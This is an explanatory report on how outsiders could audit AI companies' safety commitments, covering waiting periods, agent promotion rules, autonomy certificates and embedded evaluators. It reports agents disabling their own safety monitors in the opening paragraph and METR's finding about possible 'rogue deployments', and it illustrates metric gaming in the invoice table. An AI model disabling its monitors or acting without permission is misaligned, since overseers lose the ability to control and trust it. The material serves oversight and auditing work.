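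Continued checks also depend on monitoring that the agent can't change. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) notes that the company didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring on a system the agent can't access, and by returning the agent to full supervision after any gap in the logs until someone has explained the gap.

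## Can an outsider check that the rule was followed?

A company can read its agent's logs and question the staff who supervise it, but customers and regulators usually can't. When a vendor tells them that an agent earned its permissions, or that a new model completed its waiting period, they need someone else to check the claim.

Verification can mean checking whether the company kept its stated rule or whether keeping it made the agent safe to promote. A company that waits the full 14 days before using a new model to build its successor, but never tests the model, has kept its rule without learning anything about the risk. Breaking the rule on day 12 with one harmless request would probably do no damage.

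The two answers may already have differed in a real case, although it didn't involve a timetable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was therefore more confident about the level of risk than about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

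Amodei also wants the law to treat the two questions as separate. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability for harm.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that investigators need to produce and publish far more evidence before outsiders can verify much. This objection only partly applies to a timetable rule. The claim "we waited 14 days" is precise enough to disprove, but "the model was safe to use after 14 days" is the kind of claim Cotra criticizes.

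### Checking a 14-day wait

Suppose a company announces that it finished training a model on March 1 and first used it for capabilities research on March 15. An auditor would have to establish:

- when the clock started
- which models the wait covers
- which uses the rule barred, and whether any of them happened anyway
- what exceptions the company made, and who approved them
- what tests staff ran in the meantime, and on which version of the model.

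Once everyone accepts March 1 as the start, the auditor can check the end date by counting the days. The start is less certain. If the company finished the main training run on March 1 but kept adjusting the model until March 10, the final version had waited only five days. Filing a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights with the auditor, as annawang proposes, would expose the change.

An outsider can't use a hash to check a model that the company never filed. Under its voluntary commitment, Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and therefore have to wait. An auditor would need a list of all large training runs, and could compare it with records of computing use to see whether any were missing.

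The barred use is much harder to check, because staff may give the model plenty of other work during the wait. If an engineer asks it to speed up software that several teams share, the log will record who made the request and when, but not necessarily why. A safety researcher might also use the model legitimately, then pass on a useful trick to a colleague who builds new models and has never used this one.

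An auditor who samples the logs can easily miss violations. If staff send the model a million requests in 14 days and 1,000 of them are for barred research, an auditor who reads 500 at random has a 61% chance of finding none. The auditor would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 15,000 if only one barred request in five is recognizable from the log.

The company could make this easier by blocking its capabilities researchers' accounts from the model until day 15. The auditor could then check a list of permissions, and any changes to it, instead of guessing at the purpose of a million requests. People with access could still pass on a trick, and the block would be awkward where the same people do both kinds of research.

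The records of permission changes would also help an outsider find unlisted exceptions. An empty list of exceptions could mean that there were none or that nobody wrote them down. If the records show that a capabilities researcher gained access on day 9, someone has to explain it.

The tests bear mainly on whether the model is safe, since Anthropic's commitment doesn't require any.

### Checking a promotion

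For reliability-contingent advancement, an auditor has to check the evidence more than the date. The auditor needs a copy of the rule dated before the trial, including the metric, the pass mark and the kinds of task that count. The auditor also needs complete logs, and can check them against a source the vendor doesn't control. For example, if the bank's statement lists 1,520 payments and the agent's log lists 1,500, the log is missing 20.

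The auditor also needs to know how many earlier trials failed, since a bad agent with ten attempts may well pass one. Whoever grades the work shouldn't gain from the result. There should be a record of who authorized the promotion, when, and for which version of the agent.

Without the dated rule, a vendor can pass without falsifying anything. Suppose an invoice agent needs a correction rate of 5% or less over 200 invoices. Reviewers correct four of its 160 invoices from regular suppliers and 12 of its 40 from new ones. Nine of the 16 errors are wrong amounts or suppliers, and the other seven are wrong accounting codes. The vendor can count these errors in several ways.

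| What the vendor counts | Errors | Total | Rate | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 16 | 200 | 8% | No |
| Invoices from regular suppliers only | 4 | 160 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Only wrong amounts and wrong suppliers | 9 | 200 | 4.5% | Yes |
| Each of the five steps in handling an invoice | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% | Yes |

Each row accurately describes the same work, and some of the changes could be reasonable. Leaving out new suppliers is fine if the promotion covers only regular ones, but misleading if the agent can then pay anybody, because it got 30% of the invoices from new suppliers wrong. So besides checking the arithmetic, the auditor has to compare the tasks in the trial with the permissions that followed.

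The date on a rule doesn't show whether the rule was any good. The vendor could have chosen from the start to count steps, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would have to pass the agent.

### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

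A certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply again, though a minor update might get a quicker review. This deals well with vendors who replace a model but keep its predecessor's record.

The scheme is only a proposal, and it concerns how much an agent involves its user, not how well the agent works. A customer would know from a level 4 certificate that the agent stops for approval at certain points. The agent might still ask for approval to pay the wrong supplier, and the issuer wouldn't see whether the customer's staff read the request before approving it.

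The suggested test also leaves room for argument, because the result depends on the pass mark. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it doesn't, a user gets gradually more involved until it does. An agent might succeed on 90% of tasks alone and 97% when a user can approve or reject its actions. It would be level 5 with a pass mark of 85%, but level 4 with a pass mark of 95%. The issuer should therefore set the pass mark, and do so before seeing the results.

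### Records that a company keeps for itself

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes a record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow and lists what the agent may do, which actions need a human checkpoint, what evidence it must produce before its authority grows, and who signed off. It also includes an incident history and a version-controlled log of changes.

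An auditor of promotions would ask for much of this. Teams specify the tests and promotion criteria during the design phase, so a later change to the metric should appear in the log. The profile also has named owners and a schedule for renewing the authorization.

However, the people who check the profile work for the company. Developers and the department that will use the agent write it together, and the company's governance, risk and compliance staff approve it. The playbook is voluntary, and the World Economic Forum describes the profile as an early contribution towards a standard. An outside auditor could use a profile, but would need the company's permission to see it, and would also need other evidence that the entries were true.

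If a team doesn't meet the criteria at the end of a phase, it goes back to earlier steps until the profile is ready for approval. This is normal engineering, but it allows unlimited attempts, so an auditor should check the change log for failed rounds. The playbook also warns that tired supervisors may go through a review without really judging anything, and recommends regular exercises using cases with known answers. An outsider would learn more from the results of those exercises than from signatures on the reviews.

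Singapore's 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation. It is guidance that organizations apply themselves, without licensing or inspectors. According to the World Economic Forum, its expectations vary by setting, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorization and oversight.

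An auditor also has difficulty when a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, because each company has only its own side's logs. If the supplier's agent changes the supplier's bank details halfway through, the buyer can open its complete records and still be unable to show why. The companies can't detect this by each applying guidance to itself unless they also agree to share their logs.

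### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would see much more. Under the plan Amodei proposed in September 2026, each leading AI company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

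The case for this is that a company's own reports can be long and still selective. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work there under this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

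According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

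This arrangement is the most likely of those on offer to catch a barred use during a 14-day wait. An evaluator in the building can ask a researcher what a request was for, see the project it belonged to and ask a second person whether that sounds right. But six evaluators can't follow every team, and they could still miss a trick that colleagues share over lunch.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR says that donations fund its work and that it has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

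The objection about authority seems strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end this arrangement, even if that would now be embarrassing. Social ties probably matter less for a question like "which day did this team get access?" than for one like "was this really capabilities research?", where a friendly evaluator might accept an answer that favors Anthropic.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes external reviews but isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

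### What outsiders have published so far

No published audit appears to have checked whether an AI company kept a waiting period, or whether an agent's promotion followed its stated rule. Anthropic's waiting period is too new to have been audited, since even one that began on the day of the announcement, November 30, would last until December 14. The closest work is METR's on risk, which shows what companies have let outsiders see and publish.

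METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

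The companies couldn't veto that report, but any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its own private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when the findings looked bad. An auditor of promotions has the same problem with a vendor that reports only its successful trials. METR said that it hadn't designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

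The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had much less information to work with, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. Still, a review of this kind can find weak arguments in a report but can't find facts that the company left out.

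The deepest outside review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

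This assessment started two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and its redaction right covered any non-public information, so it doesn't show how the narrower right will work in practice. But it shows, as Cotra worries, that an evaluator can have excellent access and the public can still have little more than the evaluator's judgement to trust.

Redaction should be less of an obstacle to auditing a waiting period. The evidence that Anthropic withheld could have helped its rivals build better models, but a hash, two dates, a list of exceptions and the number of log entries an auditor read would reveal very little. A company could not justify withholding these details by saying they would help its rivals.
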